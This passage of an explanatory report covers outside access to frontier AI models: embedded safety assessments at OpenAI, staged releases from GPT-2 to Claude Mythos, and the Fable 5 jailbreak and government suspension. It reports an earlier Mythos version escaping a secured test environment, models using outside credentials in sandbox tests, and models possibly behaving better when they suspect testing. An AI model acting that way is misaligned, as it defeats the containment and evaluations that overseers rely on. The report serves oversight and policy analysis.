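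| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | No published results on internal-only models |

Apollo Research's assessment is the most extensive of those with published terms. Its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) announced that six Apollo staff would work within OpenAI for four months. They will look for signs of subversion in training, tests and the company's internal use of its models, and check whether a model's written reasoning would reveal it. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, they will be able to query intermediate checkpoints and see relevant code, datasets and training runs, including the rewards the model received. They can use the rewards to find out whether training favoured deception, which nobody could do through a chat page alone.

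METR may set its own priorities within the training run it is examining. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that this was narrower than the broad survey of misalignment METR had proposed. The two organisations have agreed in principle on a wider test of OpenAI's monitoring but have not settled its scope.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the clearest account of an outsider's access conditions. It describes six weeks of access, from early December, to a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. Transluce's staff can read raw chains of thought, selected internal tests, many transcripts, and documents in which OpenAI argues that its models are safe. They can ask for more, and OpenAI decides whether they get it. Transluce will report publicly what it requested and what OpenAI refused.

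These terms only partly fit Charnock and colleagues' levels. Transluce's access to the models is close to AL1, because its published terms do not mention fine-tuning or activations, but the transcripts and safety documents go well beyond the information in AL1. Transluce's six weeks and Apollo's four months are both longer than 20 business days, a limit that no company appeared to have exceeded as of January. Goodfire plans to analyse models' internals, which looks like the white-box work on a closed model that Charnock and colleagues had not yet seen.

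### Who assessors can talk to and what they can publish

OpenAI reviews and approves Transluce's staff before they start, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflict-of-interest problems. It also chooses which of its own employees Apollo may speak to, although Apollo can suggest names. Apollo's staff must involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantial with an OpenAI employee who contacts them but is not on the approved list, according to the US broadcaster NPR.

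This rule could prevent leaks of trade secrets, but it could also deter employees from telling assessors about problems that managers would prefer to ignore. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that employees help assessors find their blind spots. She also objected that no assessor could read OpenAI's staff messages on Slack. METR learned about the agents' earlier message boards from OpenAI researchers, so conversations with staff can reveal things that an assessor would not have known to look for.

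Apollo will publish two reports. In an article on the agreements, the blogger thezvi reports that OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how that limits its conclusions.

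Readers will therefore be able to learn that evidence is missing, but not to judge its importance for themselves. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a monitor was switched off for a month, and OpenAI declines to confirm it. Without records of its own, Apollo could report the refusal but not the claim about the monitor. The refusal might conceal a serious failure, or the engineer might have been mistaken.

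Transluce's agreement has a stricter rule that bars publication of any results on internal-only models. Most of the agents behind the Hugging Face attack were copies of such a model. If Transluce found similar behaviour in one, it could not publish the result, but it could tell the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will receive the complete report. Transluce can also take disputes over access or redactions to that committee.

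OpenAI is not paying Transluce or its staff for the pilot, but it covers computing costs and provides devices and workspace. Transluce still depends on OpenAI for further access, and it may not want to endanger the broader assessment the two plan for early 2027. METR acknowledged a similar worry when it reported on the Hugging Face attack.

### Criticism and OpenAI's reply

Transluce says its access is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) argues that assessors cannot be truly independent if the company has the final say on much of what they investigate and sets different terms for each. The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI, but the article's description of the terms largely matches the assessors' own.

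Thezvi welcomes the agreements and thinks the four organisations are good choices, but objects that none of them will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. He thinks Goodfire's role looks much like contract work, and mentions a report that OpenAI had considered buying the company for more than $5 billion. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired, and who had been closely involved with METR's report on the Hugging Face attack, argued that the terms would make it easy for OpenAI to hide what it wanted to. One of them, Mikita Balesni, said he had seen external auditors negotiate over small improvements in access after Altman had promised far more. The three researchers know the company well, but their dismissal gives them a reason to be critical.

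OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for embedded assessment and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list, and that there is a process for getting official statements about what they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on external assurance, said the company was giving deep access to some of its researchers' most sensitive tools and models. All of this can be true and still fall short of Altman's promise, because an ordinary employee does not need the company's permission for each conversation with a colleague.

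The dispute continued after the agreements were signed. On 4 December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported that Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, had complained that OpenAI was treating the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training". If that is accurate, Apollo may be unable to answer the broader questions it announced in November. A finding that one part of training did not encourage subversion would reveal little about the rest of the training or how OpenAI uses the model.

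Anthropic appears to have come closer to its pledge. METR's staff were working there in October, with much the same system access as the company's risk assessment teams, although TecnoAndroid wrote in November that OpenAI seemed to be the first company to put the idea into practice. METR has since published an assessment of how far Anthropic uses AI to speed up its research. Employee-level access is an imprecise standard, though, because companies restrict what their employees can see. An assessor with a junior engineer's access might see less than one with a narrower agreement that includes the right records.

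### What the rules require

The EU has gone furthest in making access an obligation. Its AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risk to evaluate them, and the Code of Practice sets out how. According to Hurel and colleagues, signatories commit to giving independent external evaluators "sufficient access, information, time and resources". Where appropriate, this includes access to parts of a model's internals and to versions without safeguards.

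Charnock and colleagues find more specific duties in the Code's measures and appendices. Evaluation teams should receive the system prompt, training data and past test results where these are relevant to the risk and the method of testing. After release, signatories must also give external evaluators access to the model versions with the fewest safeguards, including those models' chains of thought. But words such as "appropriate" and "sufficient" leave room for dispute. For example, a developer could claim that a week was enough for a minor update, and an evaluator could object that testing was needed to establish that the update was minor.

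Even people trying to clarify these terms use them differently. Hurel and colleagues adopt Charnock and colleagues' three levels but place raw chains of thought and system prompts in AL2, whereas Charnock and colleagues place both in AL1. A developer that promised "AL1 access" could withhold either and still meet Hurel and colleagues' definition. A regulator would do better to list the items that evaluators must receive.

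In the United States, Illinois will require audits from 2028, but the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which OpenAI and other companies signed in September 2026, is voluntary. ITPro quotes OpenAI as saying that its embedded assessments support its commitment under the Accord to independent assessments of its safety controls. Thezvi finds it plausible that the embedded assessments meet that commitment, even though they give assessors much less than Altman publicly promised.

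Neither Charnock and colleagues nor Hurel and colleagues describe a provision that requires developers to let the public test a model, or one that gives academics access because they are academics. A university group could benefit from the EU Code if a developer accepted it as an external evaluator. Otherwise, the group can use whatever the developer sells, on the same terms as everyone else. A developer could apparently meet its duties under the Code with a few well-equipped evaluators and no public access.

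## Models released in stages or to partners only

Developers sometimes release a model in stages or only to selected partners. They usually say they need time to study the model, build safeguards, or let defenders fix weaknesses the model could help attackers exploit. The value of that time depends on who has access in the meantime, what they learn, and how soon someone without access gets an equivalent model.

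### GPT-2 in four sizes

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write convincing fake news, but withheld the full version for fear of misuse (The Decoder, *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos*). OpenAI published a much smaller version first, then released three larger ones over the next nine months. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), OpenAI's report, explains that the gaps between releases gave the company time to analyse risks and benefits as the models grew.

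| Parameters (learned weights) | Released | Credibility of its text, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 124 million | February 2019 | Not given |
| 355 million | May 2019 | 6.07 |
| 774 million | August 2019 | 6.72 |
| 1.5 billion | November 2019 | 6.91 |

The credibility scores come from a survey by researchers at Cornell University, one of OpenAI's partners. The largest model scored only 0.19 points higher than the one before it, which made OpenAI more inclined to release it. Comparing a model with its predecessor is a reasonable way to judge a single stage, but a developer that makes only this comparison could approve a large increase in risk through a series of small ones.

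Another partner, a centre on extremism at the Middlebury Institute, fine-tuned GPT-2 to produce propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism. OpenAI built a detector that recognised about 95% of the largest model's text, but considered it too inaccurate to use alone. For example, if 1% of the texts on a website came from GPT-2 and the detector wrongly flagged 5% of human writing (an assumed figure), only about 16% of the flagged texts would be GPT-2's.

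OpenAI found no strong evidence of misuse during the nine months. The finding is weak because people could run the published versions on their own computers, where OpenAI could not see how they used them. The company acknowledged that it could not know of every threat.

The delay also didn't stop others from obtaining the technology for long. Two graduate students at Brown University, neither with a background in language modelling, replicated GPT-2 in August 2019, according to *How to Share Dangerous AI*. OpenAI knew of five other groups that had replicated the complete model. By November, others had released larger language models, and OpenAI said it had kept to its schedule to give the field a test case of a full staged release. The last three months were therefore more useful as practice for later staged releases than as protection. Chip Huyen, an engineer then at Nvidia, similarly said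 at the time that staging did little for a model so easy to replicate but might set a useful precedent.

A staged release can also fail if the model leaks. In 2022, Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service before publishing the weights. According to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), the weights leaked 12 days later. The same paper notes that research on a model's social effects generally takes weeks, months or sometimes years, so a 12-day stage leaves little time for it.

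### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

For several years after GPT-2, developers mostly tested their models, added safeguards and released them. On 7 April 2026, Anthropic instead announced Claude Mythos Preview and limited access to partners in Project Glasswing. The company said the model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people.

Accounts of the number of partners differ, partly because of how the announcement lists them. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names 12 organisations, including Anthropic itself. The other 11 are mostly large technology and security companies, such as Microsoft, Apple and CrowdStrike, along with the bank JPMorganChase and the non-profit Linux Foundation. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other, unnamed organisations that build or maintain critical software. Its later figure of roughly 50 initial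 partners covers both groups.

Anthropic had two reasons for limiting access. First, it expected other developers, perhaps without its concern for safety, to reach the same level before long, and it wanted defenders to fix important software before then. Second, it lacked safeguards that could reliably block the most dangerous outputs. It planned to try new ones on a less capable Claude Opus model, where a mistake would do less harm. Anthropic was therefore introducing its safeguards in stages, as well as the model. OpenAI could not do this with GPT-2 because anyone who had the weights could remove the safeguards.

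The evidence of danger was also much stronger than in 2019. Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg, on a line of code that automated tests had run five million times. The Decoder reports that it produced 181 working exploits in a test on Firefox browser flaws, while Anthropic's previous best model produced two in several hundred attempts. The software developer Simon Willison said calling a model too dangerous to release was a good way to create excitement, but he expected the caution was justified this time.

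### Flaws found and flaws fixed

According to the first update on Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic and its partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities by 22 May. The company said progress was now limited by how quickly people could verify the flaws, tell the software's maintainers and write patches, all of which took longer than finding them.

*Anthropic Reveals Claude Mythos AI Helped Discover More Than 10,000 Vulnerabilities*, a summary by Thailand's computer emergency team, ThaiCERT, reports 6,202 suspected high- or critical-severity flaws in more than 1,000 open-source projects. Reviewers had confirmed 1,726 as real flaws, of which 1,094 were high or critical. Developers had patched 97. Dividing 1,726 by 6,202 would not give the model's accuracy, because the summary does not show how many of the unconfirmed flaws were false alarms and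 how many had not been checked.

The security expert Bruce Schneier was suspicious of these results. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026), he welcomed the discoveries but found it strange that almost none had led to a patch. He objected that Anthropic withheld the details and expected people to trust it.

Anthropic has a good reason to withhold details of an unpatched flaw, since publishing them would help attackers. For many flaws it instead published a cryptographic hash, a short string calculated from a document, from which the document is practically impossible to recover. When Anthropic later releases the description, anyone can recalculate the hash to confirm that the text has not changed. Until then, outsiders can't tell whether the flaw is serious or even real. Anthropic could answer more of Schneier's objection by publishing how many flaws are waiting at each stage and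 for how long, without revealing anything about individual flaws.

Most of what Anthropic learned from the project before widening access was about other people's software. Reports of the model's own failings came mostly from Anthropic. For instance, Anthropic disclosed in the model's system card that an earlier version had escaped a secured test environment during internal use and posted details of how it got out on public websites.

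### Access through a contractor

On 21 April, Bloomberg reported that a handful of people outside the project, all in a private online chat group, had gained access to Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced it. According to Fortune (2026), one member worked for a third-party contractor, which SiliconANGLE (2026) says evaluated models for Anthropic. The group had reportedly used the model regularly since gaining access, though not for cybersecurity. Bloomberg's source supported the account with screenshots and a live demonstration.

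Anthropic said it was investigating and had no evidence that the activity had gone beyond the contractor's systems or affected Anthropic's own. The incident reportedly did little harm, but only because the people involved had other interests. The two weeks of use matter more than the limited harm, because Anthropic hosted the model and could in principle monitor every request, yet nothing in these reports suggests that it noticed the access before a journalist reported it.

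Hurel and colleagues describe the danger that someone could gain access to a hosted model through a person hired to test it. This case is closer to that danger than the 2023 leak of Meta's LLaMA was. Unlike Stability AI, Anthropic could also cut off access afterwards.

Each new partner adds another way for outsiders to get access, so the detection formula applies to leaks too. If each organisation independently had a 1% chance (an invented figure) of letting an outsider in over some period, the chance of at least one leak would be 39% for 50 organisations and 87% for 200. A developer that keeps widening a partner programme should therefore expect a leak at some point and plan to detect it quickly. Screening partners lowers the risk from each one, and Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says new members had to meet its security requirements before they got access.

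### Widening the circle

In that announcement, on 2 June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, bringing the total to about 200. They came from industries such as power, water and healthcare. Anthropic chose organisations whose software many others rely on, and estimated that for most of them, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

European public bodies had to wait for access. All 11 outside partners named in April have their headquarters in the United States. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a *Financial Times* report that the European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, and NATO received access around the time of the June expansion. If ENISA had no earlier access, then for about eight weeks the EU's specialists could not check claims that affected every government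 in the Union.

Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026) reports that Anthropic declined to name the new participants. Secrecy has a security rationale, since a public list would show attackers where they might steal access. But it also leaves outsiders unable to judge whether Anthropic chose fairly, or to know whether a competitor of an excluded firm got in.

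Choosing who gets access to a model has commercial effects. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) argues that AI companies now help decide which defenders can use the strongest tools, in an industry where advantage used to come from talent, data and infrastructure. OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber raises the same issue, although its members apply to join.

The group with access was far too small by Anthropic's own estimate. Anthropic expected hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers to need the most advanced cyber tools, and two hundred organisations are at most 0.1% of that number.

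*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) suggested that a neutral "staged release board", rather than the developer, should decide who gets early access. A board could bring in a wider range of users and reassure auditors who fear losing access if they publish unflattering results. That problem remains, since METR and Transluce both still depend on developers for further access. Anthropic has suggested that an independent body might eventually take over large cybersecurity projects like Glasswing, but in late 2026 Anthropic was still handling admissions itself.

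### One model with two sets of safeguards

On 2 June, Anthropic wrote that it did not have safeguards good enough to release Mythos-level abilities to everyone and that, as far as it knew, no other developer did either. A week later it released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, to a small number of Glasswing partners.

The two positions can be reconciled. Anthropic had said that the difficulty was making safeguards both strong and precise, and for Fable 5 it gave up much of the precision. Its classifiers blocked many requests that were probably harmless, so that a harmful one would have to look very innocent to get through. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls this a safety margin and says it was much larger than in any earlier launch.

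This arrangement lets the public use and test most of a model's abilities while reserving the rest for a smaller group. The whole release depends on the classifiers, because anyone who gets past them can use abilities meant only for partners. Before launch, Anthropic had the US government, the UK AI Security Institute, private organisations and its own staff attack the safeguards for thousands of hours in total. None of them found a universal jailbreak.

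### The order of 12 June

Two days after the release, Amazon told the US government that its researchers had got past Fable 5's safeguards. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), at least five other companies also called senior officials on the Thursday evening and Friday morning. An official said the administration had spent hours that Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model, but a source at Anthropic said the company received a call at 1 p.m. giving it 90 minutes to act, with no details of the threat.

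The government then imposed export controls. The order reached Anthropic at 5.21 p.m. and covered foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including those who worked for Anthropic. The company could not reliably check nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone.

Amazon's researchers had prompted Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an exploit. When Anthropic tried the same tasks on other models, several less capable ones identified the same vulnerabilities. All eight models tested on the exploit demonstration could reproduce it, including Anthropic's small Claude Haiku 4.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

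By the harm estimate used earlier, these results suggest that the bypass barely raised an attacker's chance of success, because the attacker could have used another model. They do not rule out that the same method could have drawn out something worse. Anthropic responds that jailbreaks differ in breadth and that this one reached only tasks inside the safety margin. The government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation later tested the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that both were extremely strong.

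Several security experts sided with Anthropic. Katie Moussouris, who runs the firm Luta Security, said the researchers behind Amazon's report had asked the kind of questions that defenders ask every day. Anthropic had brought her in to assess the report, so she was not a neutral reader. Alex Stamos, Facebook's former head of security, organised an open letter against the order. Nearly 150 security leaders had signed it by 16 June, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). He feared that American companies would stop building models that help with defensive research.

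The letter, as quoted by Fortune (2026), described Mythos-class models as quite good at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good at these tasks". If that is right, both the order and much of the secrecy around Mythos Preview were unnecessary, so Anthropic might not want to adopt the argument in full. Anthropic maintains that Mythos 5 is better at this work than any other model and that Fable 5, with its safeguards on, gives attackers no special advantage.

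The government's case is harder to assess because the letter ordering the suspension gave no specifics. An official told Axios that other models were not national security threats because they did not exceed the bar Mythos had set. A source familiar with the government's thinking said Anthropic had been overconfident, and could have avoided the order by fixing the problem or pausing access instead of dismissing the report as an isolated finding. This criticism has some merit. Anthropic had argued for two months that a model was too dangerous for the public, so it should have expected officials to react strongly to a reported hole in the safeguards.

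The government never published evidence that the bypass enabled a harmful attack. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) warns that nearly all new releases would halt if every model were withdrawn over one narrow jailbreak. It accepts that governments should be able to block unsafe models through a transparent legal process based on technical facts.

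### What the suspension changed

The government approved the return of Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Fable 5 became available again the next day, 19 days after the order. Foreign Glasswing partners waited longer for Mythos 5 while Anthropic negotiated their access with the government.

Anthropic had by then trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases. The classifier also flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Moussouris had predicted this, arguing that any fix would make the model less useful to defenders.

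The dispute also showed that there was no agreed way to judge how serious a jailbreak is. Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners began drafting one. Their proposal scores a jailbreak on how far it takes the user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort it takes to use, and how easily others could find it. Going by Anthropic's account of the Amazon report, the jailbreak would score very low on the first of these, since eight other models could do the same, and probably low on the second.

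Agreed scores would give governments and companies a common basis for debate before anyone switches off a model. But the companies drafting the scale also sell the models it will apply to. A score for capability gain depends on which other models assessors compare against, and it falls as rival models improve, even if the jailbreak stays the same.

Anthropic opened a new bounty on HackerOne for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 and promised to monitor its main reporting channels around the clock. These measures address a weakness in how the June report was communicated. Amazon's finding led to calls with senior officials within a day, and Anthropic had to respond without a full explanation of the government's concern. An independent researcher with the same finding could not have reached the White House and would have needed a working channel to the developer.

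### Government previews

On 2 June, ten days before the suspension, President Trump signed the executive order that envisages voluntary government previews of the most capable models. The order also provides for a multi-agency clearinghouse for vulnerabilities, which Axios expected to sort reports of jailbreaks and similar threats.

The export controls made cooperation look less voluntary. The official quoted by Axios said that anything at Mythos level or above would have to go through the administration, so that it could first make sure its national security systems were ready. Another person familiar with the matter called the result "a de-facto licensing regime". Under a licensing law, though, a company could read the criteria and appeal against a refusal, whereas here the threshold was classified and the company had 90 minutes.

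The government soon made a similar request of OpenAI, asking it to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at first, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026). GPT-5.6 Sol was later released to the public.

Anthropic agreed to a fuller version of the same process when it got Fable 5 back. For models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, it will give government partners early access to both the model and its safeguards, and assign technical staff to help with the tests. It will also notify officials quickly of significant jailbreaks and let them test the fixes. Government testers can do more with this access than with the public product, because they can compare the model's abilities with what the safeguards let through. But the Fable 5 episode shows that such previews may not settle whether a model should be released. The government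 shut the model down three days after launch, even though it had taken part in testing the safeguards before release. A source close to Anthropic told Axios that officials had not objected to the launch date.

### From invitation to application

Since the summer, Anthropic has moved from choosing partners towards letting organisations apply. In August, *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* announced wider access and $35 million in credits for groups that help open-source maintainers. The fund's first priority was patching live vulnerabilities in widely used projects, which suggests that the company took the backlog seriously.

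On 6 October it reorganised its Cyber Verification Program into three tiers, so that security teams could apply for the level of access that suited their work. Glasswing's members moved into the Specialized Access tier. A similar programme now admits life scientists.

| | April 2026 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted model | Mythos Preview | Mythos 5.2 |
| Who can use it | About 50 chosen organisations | Organisations that pass a verification programme |
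| Public version of the same model | None | Fable 5.2 |
| Price per million tokens, in and out | $25 and $125, after free credits | $8 and $40 |

Some companies can use the restricted model without passing verification themselves. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Claude Enterprise customers can have Mythos 5.2 scan their code through a product called Claude Security. They get the model's findings and suggested fixes. This is useful to defenders but of little use to outsiders who want to examine the model, because users can't choose what to ask it.

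By default, Anthropic keeps Mythos customers' data for 30 days to look for misuse. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes a planned alternative in which automated monitoring runs on data stored in the customer's own systems. Until that exists, a hospital or law firm with strict confidentiality rules might pass every verification check and still be unable to use the model, unless it already has an exemption.

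Restrictions on the public version have loosened too. In early testing, Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1, with cybersecurity blocks down by about 60% and biology blocks by about 40%. If those were the only two categories, roughly three-quarters of Fable 5.1's blocks concerned cybersecurity. Anthropic bases its claim that the new safeguards are just as robust on its own tests and those of testers it chose.

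Anthropic also reports better results on the model's own conduct. It ran its models through more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened test environment, where most tasks were impossible without breaking out. Mythos 5 used files or credentials from outside the environment in 39% of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. These results need serious qualification because the 5.2 models said more often than any other recent Claude model that they suspected they were being tested. Part of the improvement could be better behaviour under observation. The UK AI Security Institute, METR and a group called Frontier Design also tested the model before release.

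OpenAI seems to have divided its range in a similar way. Anthropic's benchmark table compares Mythos 5.2 with GPT-6 Astra on general tasks but with a separate model, GPT-6 Cyber, on a hacking benchmark. Mythos 5.2 scored 76.3% on that benchmark and GPT-6 Cyber scored 61%, but each company used its own set of tasks, so the scores do not show which model is better at hacking. Only a tester with access to both restricted models could determine that.

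### Whether delay protects anyone

Withholding a model protects people only until attackers can get an equivalent one, and only to the extent that defenders use the time. In June 2026, Anthropic expected many other companies to have Mythos-class models within 6 to 12 months, and warned that some might release them without safeguards.

The head start could be shorter. If open-weight models, whose safeguards users can remove, trail the frontier by four to seven months on hacking tasks, attackers would have an equivalent of Mythos Preview between August and November 2026, counting from the April announcement. That is before Anthropic's range began. In the June retests, Kimi K2.7 could reproduce everything in the Amazon report, but those flaws were simple, so the result does not show that it could match Mythos Preview on hard ones.

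The pace of repair matters as much as the lag. If defenders fix $r$ flaws a month, the lag lasts $L$ months and there are $V$ known flaws, the share they fix in time is

$$f = \frac{rL}{V}$$

as long as this is below one. The open-source figures allow a rough estimate. If developers made their 97 patches in the six and a half weeks between the launch and the May update, they were fixing about 65 flaws a month. At that pace, they would fix about 15% of the 1,726 confirmed flaws in four months, 27% in seven and 46% in twelve.

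These percentages are probably too low, because maintainers usually speed up once they have a process and Anthropic has since paid for more help. They also leave out whatever Glasswing's partners fixed in their own products. In other respects they are too high, because the number of known flaws was still growing and a patch protects nobody until people install it. Still, the calculation shows why doubling the rate of patching would help as much as doubling the delay, without restricting anyone's access.

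Later results suggest that rival models already find most of the bugs that the restricted model, Mythos 5.2, finds. An unnamed security firm told Anthropic that one in six of the confirmed bugs Mythos 5.2 found had been missed by every other frontier model it had tried. At least one other model could therefore find each of the rest. An attacker would need access to several models, some of which have safeguards, but restricting Mythos 5.2 alone can't keep most of these bugs hidden for long.

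The best evidence that a head start works comes from Firefox. Throughout 2026, Mozilla worked with Anthropic to strengthen its browser using successive Claude models. Mozilla engineer Brian Grinstead said that each round had left fewer and subtler bugs. Attackers who get a model like the earlier ones will find less than they would have in the spring. But Grinstead also said that Mythos 5.2 found roughly twice as many bugs as Mythos 5.1, so fixing everything one model finds does not make software safe from the next. Mozilla also has paid engineers to act on the reports, while a volunteer who maintains a small but widely used program may have only the weekend to work through a similar list.
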